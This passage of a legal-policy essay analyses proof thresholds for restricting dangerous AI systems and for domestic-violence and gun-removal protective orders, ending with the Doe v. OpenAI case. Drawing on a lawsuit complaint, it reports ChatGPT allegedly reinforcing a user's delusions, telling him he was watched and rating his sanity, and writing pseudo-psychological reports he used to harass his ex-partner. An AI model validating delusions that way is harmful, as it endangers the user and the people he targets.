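The formula C/(C + H) assumes that a correct restriction does no harm. That is reasonable for Paul Dyer, because if he means to attack Helen Marsh, losing the chance to wait outside her office shouldn't count as a harm. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, makes the same assumption about injunctions in general, that a defendant's loss doesn't count if all he loses is the freedom to break the law.

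The assumption fails when a provider withdraws an AI system from everyone. Someone who uses it harmlessly, such as a student practicing French, loses access whether or not the danger is real. The restriction therefore always causes the loss C, and it prevents an expected harm of p × H. It is worth imposing only when p × H is greater than C, so the threshold for p becomes C/H.

The same result follows from Kaplow's analysis of future conduct. The gain from stopping a harmful activity is the harm avoided minus the benefit people got from the activity, or H − C. Substituting this into the original comparison gives p × (H − C) > (1 − p) × C. Cancelling p × C from both sides leaves p × H > C.

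Posner's formula can undercount users' losses. He allowed a judge to add harm to outsiders to either side's total, but if users' losses are added to the defendant's side, the formula multiplies them by 1 − P, the probability that the restriction is a mistake.

The two thresholds are almost the same when the harm is much larger than the cost, and very different when it isn't.

| Harm averted, compared with cost | Threshold if only mistakes cost anything, C/(C + H) | Threshold if users lose either way, C/H |
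|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 67% | Never justified |
| Equal | 50% | Never justified |
| Twice as large | 33% | 50% |
| Nine times as large | 10% | 11% |

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 100 million users, and losing it would cost each of them an average of $0.50 a day, even after they switch to alternatives, though measured losses could be much higher or lower. An 18-day withdrawal would therefore cost users $900 million. If the chatbot is dangerous, the withdrawal would avert $5 billion of harm. Withdrawal is justified when the probability of danger exceeds a threshold of $900 million divided by $5 billion, or 18%. A regulator who thought there was a 25% chance of danger should therefore withdraw the chatbot, even though it is probably safe.

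An injunction bond, which a plaintiff posts to pay for the damage if the order turns out to be wrong, would not solve the problem. Bray notes that costs a bond will cover can be left out of the comparison, but few petitioners could post $900 million. And if the order was correct, users would get nothing from the bond for the $9 each had lost, which is too little to sue over.

### What displacement does to the sum

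H includes only the harm that the restriction averts. If the system would otherwise cause harm G, and a share d of that harm (the displacement) would still occur through competing systems, then H = (1 − d) × G.

With G at $5 billion and the users' loss still at $900 million, displacement quickly raises the threshold.

| Displacement | Harm averted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 billion | 18% |
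| 50% | $2.5 billion | 36% |
| 82% | $0.9 billion | 100% |
| 90% | $0.5 billion | 180% |

At 90%, even a regulator who was certain of the danger should leave the chatbot running, because withdrawing it would cost its users $900 million and prevent only $500 million of harm. To do more good than harm, the regulator would have to restrict the competing systems too, or find a cheaper measure such as blocking one feature.

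Displacement can also reduce the cost of a restriction, since harmless users can switch too. If switching cut the users' loss and the harm averted by the same proportion, the threshold would stay the same. The example assumes that the $0.50 is what users lose after switching, so C already includes that reduction. But a person planning an attack may try harder to find a substitute than someone who wants help with a cover letter, in which case displacement would reduce the benefit of a restriction more than its cost. The suspension of two Claude models in June 2026 provides some evidence on displacement.

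### What an alarm proves

None of these thresholds can be applied without an estimate of p, and p can be low even after a positive result from a test that sounds accurate. Suppose a provider's software raises alerts about 1,000 users who may be planning violence, and 20 of them are. A further test catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, so it flags 18 of the 20 dangerous users and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Of the 67 people flagged, only 27% are dangerous.

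Whether the provider should cut off all 67 users depends on how bad each kind of error is. The formula for a single person, C/(C + H), is approximately right here because each cutoff affects one user. If leaving a dangerous user online is nine times as bad as cutting off a harmless one, the threshold is 10%, and the provider should cut off all 67. Under a preponderance standard, it should cut off none of them on this evidence alone.

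The result also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of dangerous users among the original alerts. If 200 of the 1,000 were dangerous, the same test would flag 180 of them and 40 harmless users, and p would be 82%. If only 2 were dangerous, p would be about 3%, below even the 10% threshold. The judge therefore needs the provider to report the base rate as well as the test's accuracy.

Lawyers disagree about whether a court should use base rates against an individual. Kaplow thinks ignoring them in decisions about future conduct would be harmful, and notes that no doctor would interpret a medical test without them. Allen and Stein object that a base rate is not evidence about the particular person. If one company owns 80% of the buses in a town, that figure is the same whether or not one of its buses hit the victim.

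The disagreement matters less if someone can quickly review each case. Suppose an employee reads the flagged conversations and clears nine in ten of the harmless users and none of the dangerous ones. About 5 harmless users and 18 dangerous ones remain, and p rises from 27% to 78%. If the reading takes an hour, suspending all 67 users for that hour would be much easier to defend than suspending them for three weeks.

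### Short orders and their renewals

A shorter restriction doesn't always need less proof. Withdrawing the invented chatbot for three days instead of 18 would reduce the cost to users from $900 million to $150 million. But if the $5 billion of harm would arrive evenly over the 18 days, the shorter withdrawal would avert only a sixth of it, about $833 million, so the threshold would still be 18%.

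A short order justifies a lower threshold when most of the harm would occur while the order is in force. Suppose criminals have just discovered a flaw in the chatbot, and the provider can repair it in three days. If all $5 billion of harm would occur before the repair, a three-day withdrawal would prevent it at a cost of $150 million, and the threshold would fall to 3%.

Irreversible harm also favors a short order, provided that the order is easy to reverse. In Bray's example, if a court lets a defendant publish a trade secret now, an order against publication at the end of the case will be worthless. Brooks, who rejects most of the usual balancing, agrees that a court should prefer a remedy it can later reverse, other things being equal. By the same reasoning, a judge might briefly stop a company from releasing a model for anyone to download, because the company could still release it a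 week later, whereas copies already downloaded can't be recalled.

Bray also stresses that judges learn as a case goes on. They can limit an order to a day or a week and revisit it when they know more. But the chance to learn more doesn't justify a restriction by itself. If engineers can test the chatbot for three days while it stays online, the judge will know as much at the end as if it had been switched off. The restriction still has to prevent enough harm in those three days to justify its $150 million cost. Switching a system off may even slow the learning, since nobody can then observe how people use it.

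Repeated renewals can undo the case for a low threshold. If a court renews the three-day order five times, the chatbot is offline for 18 days and users lose the full $900 million. After a year, they would have lost more than $18 billion to avert a $5 billion harm. A judge who considers only the next three days at each renewal will weigh a loss of $150 million every time and may never notice the total.

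A renewal should require new evidence and a higher threshold, because the argument for the original order can't be right every time. That argument was that nearly all the danger lay in the first three days. If the petitioner says the same thing about the next three, either the earlier forecast was wrong, which should lower the judge's estimate of p, or the order postponed the harm without preventing it. The expense of the earlier orders alone should not lead the judge to refuse a renewal, since refusing won't get that money back. Washington's renewal rule for domestic violence orders puts the burden on the respondent, so applying it here would make renewals easier to get.

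### Very large harms

Some people fear that an AI system could help someone start a pandemic or shut down a power grid. If the harm would be $1 trillion and the withdrawal would still cost $900 million, the threshold is 0.09%, or about one chance in 1,100. Even with 99% displacement, the withdrawal would avert $10 billion of harm, and the threshold would be only 9%.

The conclusion is sound if the estimates are, because people reasonably take precautions against unlikely disasters. But nobody can tell a probability of 0.05% from one of 0.2% from a few affidavits, and the answer depends on the difference. A petitioner could also win without better evidence of danger by describing a worse disaster, because doubling H halves the threshold. A court using the formula for such harms would need evidence for H as well as for p, including a specific account of how the system would cause the disaster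 and why a competing system would not cause it just as readily.

An irreversible harm is still finite. If it were infinite, the threshold would be zero, and any system that might conceivably cause such a harm would have to stay off forever. Restrictions can do irreversible damage too, a point the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes about injunctions generally in an article summarized by the legal blog Comparative Patent Remedies (2018). A small AI company could go bankrupt during a month offline, as Swygert feared had happened to the stapler manufacturer, and winning the case later would not bring the company back.

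A very low threshold is also easy to abuse. Kaplow argues that strong proof requirements are especially valuable when a government might use the courts against its political opponents, because it can focus its resources on one target and may fabricate evidence. A government that wanted to punish an AI company would find it much easier if it had to show only a 1 in 1,100 chance of catastrophe. But as Kaplow concedes, it is hard to know in advance which cases are abusive, and demanding strong proof in all of them would also block restrictions sought for good reasons.

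## What protective orders prevent, and how often they are misused

Supporters of a low threshold for protective orders often argue that wrongly refusing one can lead to a death, while wrongly granting one has minor consequences. In the formula C/(C + H), this means H is large and C is small. Research can test both assumptions, though not equally well. Many studies have tried to measure how much violence the orders prevent, but the evidence on wrongly granted orders comes mostly from interviews, opinion surveys and individual cases.

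### Do protective orders reduce violence?

In 1990, Finn and Colson reported that no published study had scientifically evaluated whether protective orders reduce domestic violence. Dozens have appeared since, and many follow people who obtained orders and count how many respondents broke them. TK Logan reviewed this work in a chapter of Fleury-Steiner, Hefner and Miller's *Civil Court Responses to Intimate Partner Violence and Abuse* (2020) and found violation rates from 23% to 70%. One analysis that combined 32 studies put the rate at 40%. *Effectiveness, Victim Safety, Characteristics, and Enforcement of Protective Orders* reviewed 43 articles and put it at 40% to 50%.

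The reported violation rate depends partly on whom researchers ask. Victims report more violations than police records show, according to *The Effectiveness of Protection Orders in Reducing Recidivism in Domestic Violence* (2019), a review of 25 studies. In one study Logan cites, only 65% of the women whose partners had broken an order told the police.

A violation rate is a poor measure of an order's benefit. Paul Dyer would violate a no-contact order by sending Helen Marsh a single text message, even if the order had stopped him from waiting outside her office. And if he obeyed it completely, he might have left her alone without it. Researchers in one study asked women why they thought their partners had obeyed an order. Most (80%) said he didn't want trouble with the law, but 15% said he had moved on and no longer cared.

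To find out whether the orders work, researchers have to compare victims who have them with similar victims who don't. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Protection orders for domestic violence*, a review by Dowling, Morgan and colleagues (2018), combined such comparisons and found that orders were associated with a small but statistically significant reduction in domestic violence. The Inter-American Development Bank, which keeps a public database of crime prevention research, rates the approach "promising" based on this review. However, the research organization 3ie lists its confidence in the review as "Low".

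The main reason for caution is that people who get orders differ from people who don't. Marsh has already left Dyer, has a job, and is willing to call the police. If she is safer a year later than a woman who stayed with a violent partner and never went to court, the reason may be the order or the fact that she left. This selection bias makes orders look more effective than they are. Selection can also make them look less effective. If victims go to court only when the danger is at its worst, those with orders start out at higher risk, and an order that helped them could look useless. Nobody knows which bias is larger, and the 2019 review rated most of the studies it examined as having a high risk of bias.

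The studies agree that orders appear to work better when the victim has few ties to the abuser and can live independently, and worse against offenders with a history of crime, violence or mental health problems. Violations are also less common among respondents who have never been arrested for violence and who don't stalk. Orders therefore seem to work least well against the most dangerous people. H counts only the harm an order would avert, so a judge who includes a possible murder in H will set the threshold too low if the order would do little to prevent it.

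Studies that compare the same women before and after an order find much larger improvements. In research that Logan describes, 67% of mothers said their children had seen or heard violence in the six months before the order, and 14% said so for the six months after. Even when a partner violated the order, the women reported less abuse than before. But people tend to ask for an order at an unusually bad time, so some of the improvement would have come without it.

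The same problem affects an estimate that every dollar spent on issuing orders avoided $30.75 in other costs, such as medical harm, lost work and damaged property. The estimate assumes that abuse would otherwise have continued at its earlier level, which is too generous. But even if nine-tenths of the improvement would have happened anyway, the orders would still have saved about $3 for each dollar spent. The estimate includes savings to victims and taxpayers but no losses to respondents.

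Enforcement may matter as much as the order itself. The 2019 review found fewer violations when courts combined orders with arrests. Logan gives two cases, each blended from several real ones. In the first, police arrested a man all six times he contacted his wife in a year, and he stopped. In the second, police told a woman they couldn't act unless they saw a violation themselves, and her former partner broke the order more than 150 times in six months.

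### Gun-removal orders and suicide

Gun-removal orders give researchers a harder outcome to count, because deaths appear in official records. Swanson, Zeoli and colleagues (2024), in *Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States*, identified 4,583 people who had received such orders in California, Connecticut, Maryland and Washington. Forty-five of them later died by suicide, 20 with a gun. The researchers then estimated how many would have died if they had kept their guns:

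1. They worked out how many suicide attempts probably lay behind the 45 deaths. About 90% of attempts with a gun are fatal, so 20 gun deaths imply about 22 attempts. Most other methods are far less deadly, so the other 25 deaths imply 794 attempts.
2. They assumed that without the orders, 39% of all these attempts would have involved a gun.
3. They applied the 90% fatality rate to those attempts and left the rest as they were, which gave about 315 expected deaths.
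4. They subtracted the 45 deaths that had occurred. That left about 270 averted suicides, or one for every 17 orders.

The 39% in the second step comes from the researchers' earlier work on gun ownership in different states. A newer study of handgun owners in California suggests 28%, which changes the result to about one suicide prevented for every 23 orders. Among the 2,850 people whose petitions mentioned a risk of suicide, the estimate is one for every 13 orders using 39% and one for every 18 using 28%. Earlier, smaller studies in Connecticut and Indiana used the same method and estimated one for every 10 to 20.

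These figures are less precise than they look. Only 1% of attempts by the least deadly methods are fatal, so the researchers counted each death by these methods as evidence of 100 attempts. They then assumed that 39 of the 100 would have involved a gun, and that about 35 of those would have been fatal. One more or one fewer such death therefore changes the estimate by about 35 lives. The researchers could not calculate a margin of error.

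The method also has no comparison group. It assumes that people would have made the same number of attempts with or without an order, which could make the estimate too low. Police in Connecticut took 55% of respondents to a hospital emergency department, where some may have received help and then made no attempt.

Other evidence supports this. Guns accounted for 44% of the suicides among people who had received orders, compared with about 70% among men in the five states where gun ownership is highest. Only eight of the 20 gun suicides happened while an order was in force. A separate comparison of states found that Indiana's law was associated with a 7.5% fall in gun suicides over ten years. A study of San Diego County found no significant effect, but judges there had issued only 355 orders in four years, in a population of 2.6 million.

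When a court removes a suicidal person's gun, the substitutes are much less dangerous, which is an advantage that many other restrictions lack. The person can try another way, but about nine in ten people survive an attempt without a gun, and most survivors do not later die by suicide.

If one in 17 orders prevents a suicide, the orders are worthwhile as long as a death is more than 17 times as bad as one person losing his guns for up to a year. Most people would readily agree that it is, and would probably still agree that the orders are worthwhile if the figure were one in 170. The view that false negatives are grave and false positives are minor is most convincing here.

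### Petitions with another purpose

Complaints about misuse mostly concern divorce and custody cases. A protective order can remove a parent from the family home and limit contact with the children before a family court has decided either question, so a spouse who isn't afraid may still have a reason to seek one.

*Post-Separation Conflict and the Use of Family Violence Orders* (Parkinson, Cashmore and Single, 2011) provides the most detailed evidence. Family violence orders are the Australian form of protective order. The researchers interviewed 181 parents from 164 families who had disputed the care of their children after separating, including both parents in 17 of the families. They had recruited the parents for studies of other subjects, such as what happens when one parent wants to move away, not because of any violence. In 61 of the families (37%), one former partner had asked for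 an order against the other.

Some of the women described severe violence. One had suffered broken bones and been suffocated. She applied for an order after her former partner threatened to blow her up and tried to run her off the road. But only a minority of the women who had sought orders reported injuries or bruising. Others described shouting, broken furniture, constant phone calls or a former husband who kept walking into the house. Several people used an order to establish who would live in the family home.

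Lawyers sometimes suggested protective orders to clients who weren't afraid. Michael wanted his former wife, Isobel, to stop coming back to the house to collect possessions. By his account she had threatened to kill him, which gave him legal grounds for an order, but he wasn't afraid of her. His solicitor told him he might need an order to keep her out. Isobel said that there had never been any violence and that he had invented an attack with a cup.

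In another family, Luke's wife, Kylie, obtained a temporary order against him. A lawyer and a psychologist advised him to apply for one against her in case the violence became an issue in a custody dispute. He did, although he didn't think he needed protection. Kylie's father later told him that a solicitor had suggested her application to give her the best chance of keeping the children.

Parkinson and colleagues distinguish whether the grounds for an order are true from whether the petitioner seeks it mainly out of fear, though people often confuse the two. Bitter separations produce plenty of shouting and threats, so a petitioner with a tactical motive often doesn't need to lie. Michael's petition could have been both tactical and truthful.

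Whether an order is a false positive depends only on whether the respondent was dangerous, which neither question settles. A wife might exaggerate one incident in a petition against a husband who is about to attack her, and another might describe every phone call accurately when she is in no danger.

The study doesn't give a rate of tactical petitions. Most participants came through private lawyers, and many of their cases had gone to trial, so they were unusually likely to be in bitter disputes. The researchers also say they could not determine which account was true when two conflicted.

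The other evidence on tactical petitions is opinion. Parkinson and colleagues cite surveys of magistrates in New South Wales and Queensland, and interviews with 40 family lawyers reported in *The views of family lawyers on apprehended violence orders after parental separation* (Cashmore, Webster and Parkinson, 2011). Magistrates and lawyers see many more cases than a researcher can, but they seldom learn what happened inside the home. Family lawyers hear mostly from one side, and magistrates hear from both but often very briefly. Observers in Victoria in the 1990s timed the typical application at about three minutes, and a later study in New South Wales found much the same.

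In a 2009 Australian survey of more than 12,500 members of the public, 49% agreed that women in custody battles often invent or exaggerate claims of domestic violence, and 28% disagreed. Men were more likely to agree than women, by 56% to 42%. These answers measure how common the suspicion is, and most respondents had no way of knowing whether it was correct.

American commentary adds examples of misuse but no estimate of how common it is. The two law school clinic cases described earlier were composites, and *Letterman Case Shows Problems with Restraining Orders*, an opinion column by Leving and Sacks, bases its criticism on one notorious order.

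### Why a withdrawn petition is not a false one

In New South Wales, about 45% of applications never lead to a final order. In Victoria, petitioners withdraw or courts dismiss about 40% of applications, and petitioners drop another 5% or 6% after the respondent gives a formal promise, called an undertaking. Each of these outcomes can follow a justified application as well as an unjustified one, so these percentages don't measure how many applications were false alarms.

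| How the case ended | If the danger was real | If it was not |
|---|---|---|
| The petitioner stopped coming to court | She was afraid to face him, or they reconciled | She already had what she wanted, such as the house |
| She withdrew after he gave an undertaking | His promise seemed to be enough protection | He gave it to avoid the expense of a hearing |
| The judge dismissed the case after a hearing | Her evidence was too weak | The evidence contradicted her |
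| He accepted the order without admitting anything | He expected to lose | He gave up to avoid a fight in court |

Most cases in the New South Wales study ended in the way described in the last row. Nobody tests the evidence in these cases, so a final order does not prove that the respondent was dangerous.

The case of Vicki, one of the women in the Australian interviews, shows how misleading the figures can be. Her husband had once punched her in the face. Years later, after she decided to leave him, he began shouting abuse at her in front of their sons, and she got an order that made him move out. She dropped it when he promised to let her stay in the house and not to harass her. That afternoon he came back with his bags and told the children he was home, and she applied again the next day. Court statistics would count her first application as withdrawn.

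Respondents' own accounts are no better a measure of misuse. Richard, another participant, called the three orders against him "misuse of the law". His former wife, Lauren, described black eyes, a broken wrist and broken ribs, and a court had convicted him of assaulting her. A survey based on respondents' opinions of the orders against them would have counted all three of his as unjustified.

Some complaints of misuse are more persuasive. Alexander said he had defeated five applications and proved each time that the claims were lies. Two weeks before appealing against a court decision that had gone against her, a former partner accused Daniel of hitting his two sons on the head. He said the court eventually dismissed the claim as false. A dismissal after a judge has heard the evidence is stronger evidence of a false claim than a withdrawal is, but both accounts come from one side only.

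None of this research has produced a reliable false-positive rate. To calculate one, researchers would have to take a random sample of petitions, including those judges granted, and establish independently whether each respondent was dangerous at the time. Medical records and phone logs would help in some cases, but in many others the only evidence would be the same two conflicting accounts the judge heard.

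### When the abuser gets the order

An abuser can also use the procedure against the victim. In six of the 61 families in the Australian study, both former partners applied for orders. Carolyn said that after police served her former partner with her application, he phoned to tell her he would now make allegations about her. He then applied for his own order because she had sworn at him on the phone. She said he had edited the recording he used as evidence. He got the order, and she spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on legal fees.

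Lawyers call this behavior systems abuse, meaning the use of courts and agencies to keep controlling someone. The University of Melbourne's *Family violence protection orders can be a lifeline* describes respondents in Australia who exploit the split between state courts, which issue protective orders, and federal courts, which decide most parenting disputes. They play one court off against the other, delay cases and force the victim into further contact.

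Police can mistake a victim for the aggressor without any such plan. They usually arrive after a single incident and ask who hit whom. A woman who scratched her partner while he was choking her may be the one who left a visible mark. In one case summarized in *Myths and Misunderstandings*, a woman named Celia faced criminal charges and a protective order, both of which were dismissed after the court accepted her account of the violence.

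Either partner can be mistaken for the abuser. Simon told the Australian researchers that he started filming his former partner while she was hitting him and smashing things. Two days later, police came to his door because she had reported that he attacked her. He showed them the video, and they served the order on her instead. Without it, police would have had only the couple's conflicting accounts.

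An order against the wrong person in a violent couple combines both kinds of error, because it restrains someone who poses no danger and leaves the dangerous person free. The dangerous person can also use the order against the victim by calling the police to report a violation. The formula C/(C + H) doesn't account for the possibility that a mistaken order increases the danger, so a judge who suspects that the petitioner may be the aggressor should add the extra danger to C.

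It is hard to say how often this happens. Women made up 19% of respondents in Victoria, but that figure includes both violent women and victims without separating them. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge the argument that police miss the history behind an incident, but reply that officers who hear two conflicting histories can do little except refer the matter to a court.

### The order against David Letterman

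On December 15, 2005, Colleen Nestler of Santa Fe, New Mexico, asked a court for protection from David Letterman, a talk-show host who recorded his program in New York and whom she had never met. CBS News' *Letterman Restraining Order Tossed* reports that she accused him of causing her "mental cruelty" and "sleep deprivation" since May 1994 and forcing her into bankruptcy. In an attached letter, she wrote that Letterman used code words, gestures and "eye expressions" on the air to tell her that he wanted to marry her and train her as his co-host. When he joked "Marry me, Oprah" in an advertisement for the show, she took it as a proposal and concluded that Oprah was one of her code names.

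Nestler asked the court to keep Letterman at least 3 yards away and to order him not to think of her. Judge Daniel Sanchez signed a temporary order the same day. It required Letterman to stay 100 yards from her, her home and her workplace, and not to contact, threaten, harm or annoy her, according to *Is This Some Solstice Fool's Joke?*, a legal blog post whose author obtained the papers. These were standard terms, which is presumably why the exclusion zone was much larger than she had requested. When a reporter asked Sanchez whether he might have made a mistake, he said no, and that he had read the application.

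Letterman's lawyers asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing that New Mexico courts had no power over a Connecticut resident and that Nestler had never served him with the papers. The judge agreed to lift it on December 27, the Jamaica Gleaner reported in *Judge tosses out restraining order against David Letterman* (2005). When he asked Nestler about her evidence at the hearing, she said she had no proof. She also said that if Letterman or his representatives came near her, she would break their legs.

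The judge said he had granted the original order as a matter of "proper pleading". The Independent's *US chat show host who sent 'coded messages' has restraining order lifted* takes this to mean that Nestler had filled out the paperwork correctly. If so, the order met several of the safeguards the federal court listed in *Blazel*. A judge made the decision and set a hearing for January 12, and Nestler gave a detailed account of things she had watched herself. But she described nothing that a reasonable person would consider dangerous, and a rule requiring specific facts does little good unless someone checks whether those facts make sense.

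Letterman had reason to fear strangers. Police had arrested another woman, Margaret Mary Ray, several times over five years for stalking him. If he had asked for an order against Ray, his form might have looked much like Nestler's, since both would have described years of unwanted attention from a stranger. But a judge could have confirmed his claims with one call to the police, whereas nothing outside Nestler's letter supported hers. A judge can check for evidence beyond the petitioner's own words even when the respondent is absent. Requiring such evidence would be unfair to a victim of abuse at home, who may have no witnesses, but it would do little harm in a case between strangers.

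The Letterman order proves that a judge can grant a baseless petition, but not how many judges do. It became news because the respondent was famous. His lawyers got it lifted in 12 days, but an unknown man with the same problem might have had to wait for the January hearing.

### What a wrong order costs

Apart from the insult and the legal fees, the order hardly affected Letterman, because he lived about 2,000 miles from Nestler. A wrong order would usually do more harm to someone who shares a home and children with the petitioner.

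A father can lose his home first, and without warning. Adrian, one of the Australian fathers, returned from visiting his parents to find his wife had changed the locks. A police sergeant told him how an order would work if she accused him of trying to break in.

Contact with children may be the most serious loss, because nobody can give the time back. Steven said that his former partner had kept his daughter from him for four or five months. When he repeatedly phoned to speak to her, her mother got an order against him for harassment, and he was told to go to court if he wanted to see his daughter. Daniel cleared himself, but it took nine court appearances over 12 months. An order may also exclude a family from mediation, which Parkinson and colleagues think could help many couples whose fights do not involve serious danger or control.

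An order can threaten a respondent's job if he carries a gun for work, as some security guards do, or if he and the petitioner work in the same building. The federal gun ban can also apply after a hearing, even if the respondent doesn't attend. The legal blog that covered the Letterman case noted that if Letterman had received proper notice, skipped the hearing and had a permanent order issued against him, he might have committed a federal crime by picking up a gun.

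A father under a mistaken order can be arrested for something as ordinary as phoning his own house to say good night to his children. If the court convicts him, he will have a criminal record that he would not have had without the order.

Wrong orders harm other people as well, including children, who lose time with a parent. Victims who really are in danger may get less help if police come to regard the orders as routine. Parkinson and colleagues raise this worry and point to a study in Queensland, where police, prosecutors and magistrates often treated violations as minor. The study is consistent with their explanation but doesn't confirm it, since officials might have taken violations lightly even if courts had issued fewer orders.

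The harm done by a false positive therefore depends mostly on what the order requires. A court can apply a low threshold to an order that keeps a stranger away, because the stranger gives up almost nothing. An order that removes a parent from home is a far greater burden, which is a good reason for California's rule that a petitioner needs additional evidence to get one.

### The case against demanding more proof

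Making protective orders harder to get would reduce the number granted wrongly, but advocates for victims say it would also leave people in danger, because real victims often have no better evidence than people who make false claims. Violence at home seldom has outside witnesses, and a victim who has hidden it for years may have no medical or police record.

In one of Logan's composite cases, a woman asked three times for an order against her former husband, and the court granted it only after he broke into her home. She never heard from him again. If the order would have worked as well the first time, granting it then would have prevented the break-in.

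Victims may also be slow to apply. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Consideration of protection orders and family violence* contrasts the findings on tactical petitions with other studies in which victims went to court only as a last resort. Some women in the Australian interviews had suffered physical violence and never applied. Applying can provoke a violent man, and one woman, Vicki, said that her husband's behavior became much worse as soon as she sought her first order. A stricter test would give such women another reason not to apply.

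Whether a stricter test for granting orders would do more good than harm depends on how many petitions are unfounded. In a hypothetical example, a court receives 100 petitions, and the danger is real in 90 of them. A stricter test would stop half of the unfounded petitions but also a fifth of the well-founded ones. It would prevent 5 wrong orders and leave 18 people in danger without protection, so it would be worth having only if a wrong order were more than 3.6 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If the danger were real in only 50 of the 100, the same test would prevent 25 wrong orders and leave 10 people in danger without protection, so it would be worth having unless a wrong refusal were more than 2.5 times as bad as a wrong order.

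The two sides of this debate tend to make different assumptions about how many petitions are unfounded, and neither can show that it is right without a reliable estimate of the false-positive rate. A legislature still has to set a threshold for granting orders, and the severity of the possible harm is a reason to favor protection when the order is short and its terms are mild.

Some reforms might reduce wrong orders without turning victims away. Longer hearings would help, but courts have so many cases that doubling their resources would raise the time for each only from three minutes to six, Parkinson and colleagues calculate. In many separations, they would prefer courts to use a different kind of order that keeps the parents apart without calling either of them violent and mostly without involving the police. This would spare respondents the stigma and the risk of arrest, but it might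 protect petitioners less, because fear of the law is the main reason women give for a partner obeying an order.

Lowering the threshold for an order has limits too. Susan and Jim, another couple in the Australian study, both said that their ten-year marriage had been free of violence. After they separated, Jim once ripped a phone out of the wall, and they shouted at each other when they handed over the children. About nine months after Susan moved out, Jim told her father that she was dead, and that night someone blew up her father's truck and wrecked her house. The researchers concluded that nobody could have predicted it. If courts granted orders on the basis of shouting alone, they would have to grant them in a great many separations, nearly all of which end without such an attack.

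## A court order cutting one user off ChatGPT

In April 2026, a woman in San Francisco asked a judge to make OpenAI cut off her former boyfriend's access to ChatGPT. Her lawsuit, *Doe v. OpenAI*, is the closest known case to a protective order for AI. She sued on a Thursday under the name Jane Doe, and by the following Monday Judge Harold Kahn had granted part of her request. The public papers don't name the man.

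### Doe's account

Most of what is known about the case comes from the *Complaint* (2026) by Edelson PC, Doe's law firm. It gives her account of events, and a temporary order does not settle whether that account is true.

The man, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, spent months talking to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and came to believe he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. According to the complaint, the chatbot told him that powerful forces were watching him. When Doe urged him to see a mental health professional, he replied that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity". After she ended the relationship, he had ChatGPT write dozens of reports about her that looked like psychological assessments. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and gave her 26%. He sent the reports to her family, friends and business contacts.

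On August 28, 2025, OpenAI deactivated the user's account for activity it labeled "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company rejected the appeal the same day. The next day it wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, apologized and restored his access. Doe knows this because he blind-copied her on his emails to the company.

In November she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse naming him as her stalker and asked the company to ban him permanently. It replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that it was reviewing the information, but she heard nothing more. At the end of December he left a voicemail warning that she might not walk away "with your legs intact", and a week later he texted to ask who was going to kill her.

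Police arrested him in January on four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A criminal court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. The state took too long to move him there from jail, and on April 8 the court ordered his release. Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI that day and sued the next day.

### What she asked for and what she got

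The table compares the requests in Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) with the terms reported in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

| What Doe wanted OpenAI to do | What OpenAI had already agreed to | What Kahn ordered on April 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off the man's access to ChatGPT and its other products | Suspend his accounts "pending a full review" | Keep the accounts suspended until a hearing on May 6 |
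| Make sure he had not opened new accounts | Take some steps to stop him from opening them | Not reported |
| Tell Doe if he tried to get back in | No commitment | Not reported |
| Warn other possible victims and the police of any threat | No commitment | Not reported |
| Preserve his chat logs and give her copies | No commitment to give her copies | Give copies to her lawyers by April 17 |

OpenAI said it had suspended the account on April 8, so the main part of the order only kept that suspension in place. Doe's lawyers wanted it anyway because OpenAI had banned the man once before and reversed the ban within a day. The order barred OpenAI from restoring his account before May 6.

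An order like this has less effect than it seems to. Let r be the probability that OpenAI would have restored the account before May 6 without the order. If the man was dangerous, the order prevented an expected harm of r × H, and if he was not, it caused him an expected loss of r × C. Since r multiplies both, it cancels out and the threshold is still C/(C + H). But if r was 5%, the order had a 95% chance of making no difference to his access.

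Disclosing the chat logs is a bigger change than suspending the account, because a court can restore the account on May 6 if it decides the suspension was a mistake, but it can't make a lawyer forget what she has read. Months of conversations with a chatbot may include a person's medical worries, finances and fantasies. The logs may also have been the best evidence of what he was planning, and only OpenAI held them. Doe wanted to use them to decide how to protect herself and to support her dealings with the police. A more cautious order would have had the judge, or a neutral person the judge chose, read the logs first and pass on only what concerned a threat.

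Disclosure can take much longer in other cases. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) describes a ruling that came ten months after a shooter killed eight people in British Columbia. A federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the shooter's conversations confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed. Doe's lawyers were to get their copies within four days because they were trying to prevent an attack, while the Tumbler Ridge ruling concerned one that had already happened.

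No report of the May 6 hearing could be found, so it is unclear whether Kahn extended the suspension, let it lapse or never had to decide because the two sides reached an agreement. The case therefore shows how such an order begins, but not how a court would review one.

### How good the evidence was

Doe supported her application with a sworn declaration, as Helen Marsh would have done in Fresno. She had firsthand knowledge of the voicemails, the texts and the reports her family received. The user's release had made the danger more urgent. On these points, her application resembles one for an ordinary protective order and is stronger than many.

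Her evidence about ChatGPT was weaker because she had never seen the man's conversations. Her lawyers relied on the documents he sent her, his emails to OpenAI, and one screenshot of a list of conversation titles. They stressed two titles, "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation".

Eugene Volokh, a law professor who read the exhibits, suggested on The Volokh Conspiracy that the second title probably referred to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates the fetus. The complaint supports this reading, since its list of his files includes one about "Fetal Asphyxiation from Maternal Sleep Apnea". A judge who saw only the title could easily have mistaken a medical delusion for a murder plan.

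The timing of these conversations is uncertain too. The complaint states that the account already contained both when an OpenAI employee reviewed it in August and decided to restore it. But the man sent Doe the screenshot around September 25, and elsewhere the complaint cites the titles as proof that he got worse after his account was restored. If he began the conversations in September, the employee could not have seen them.

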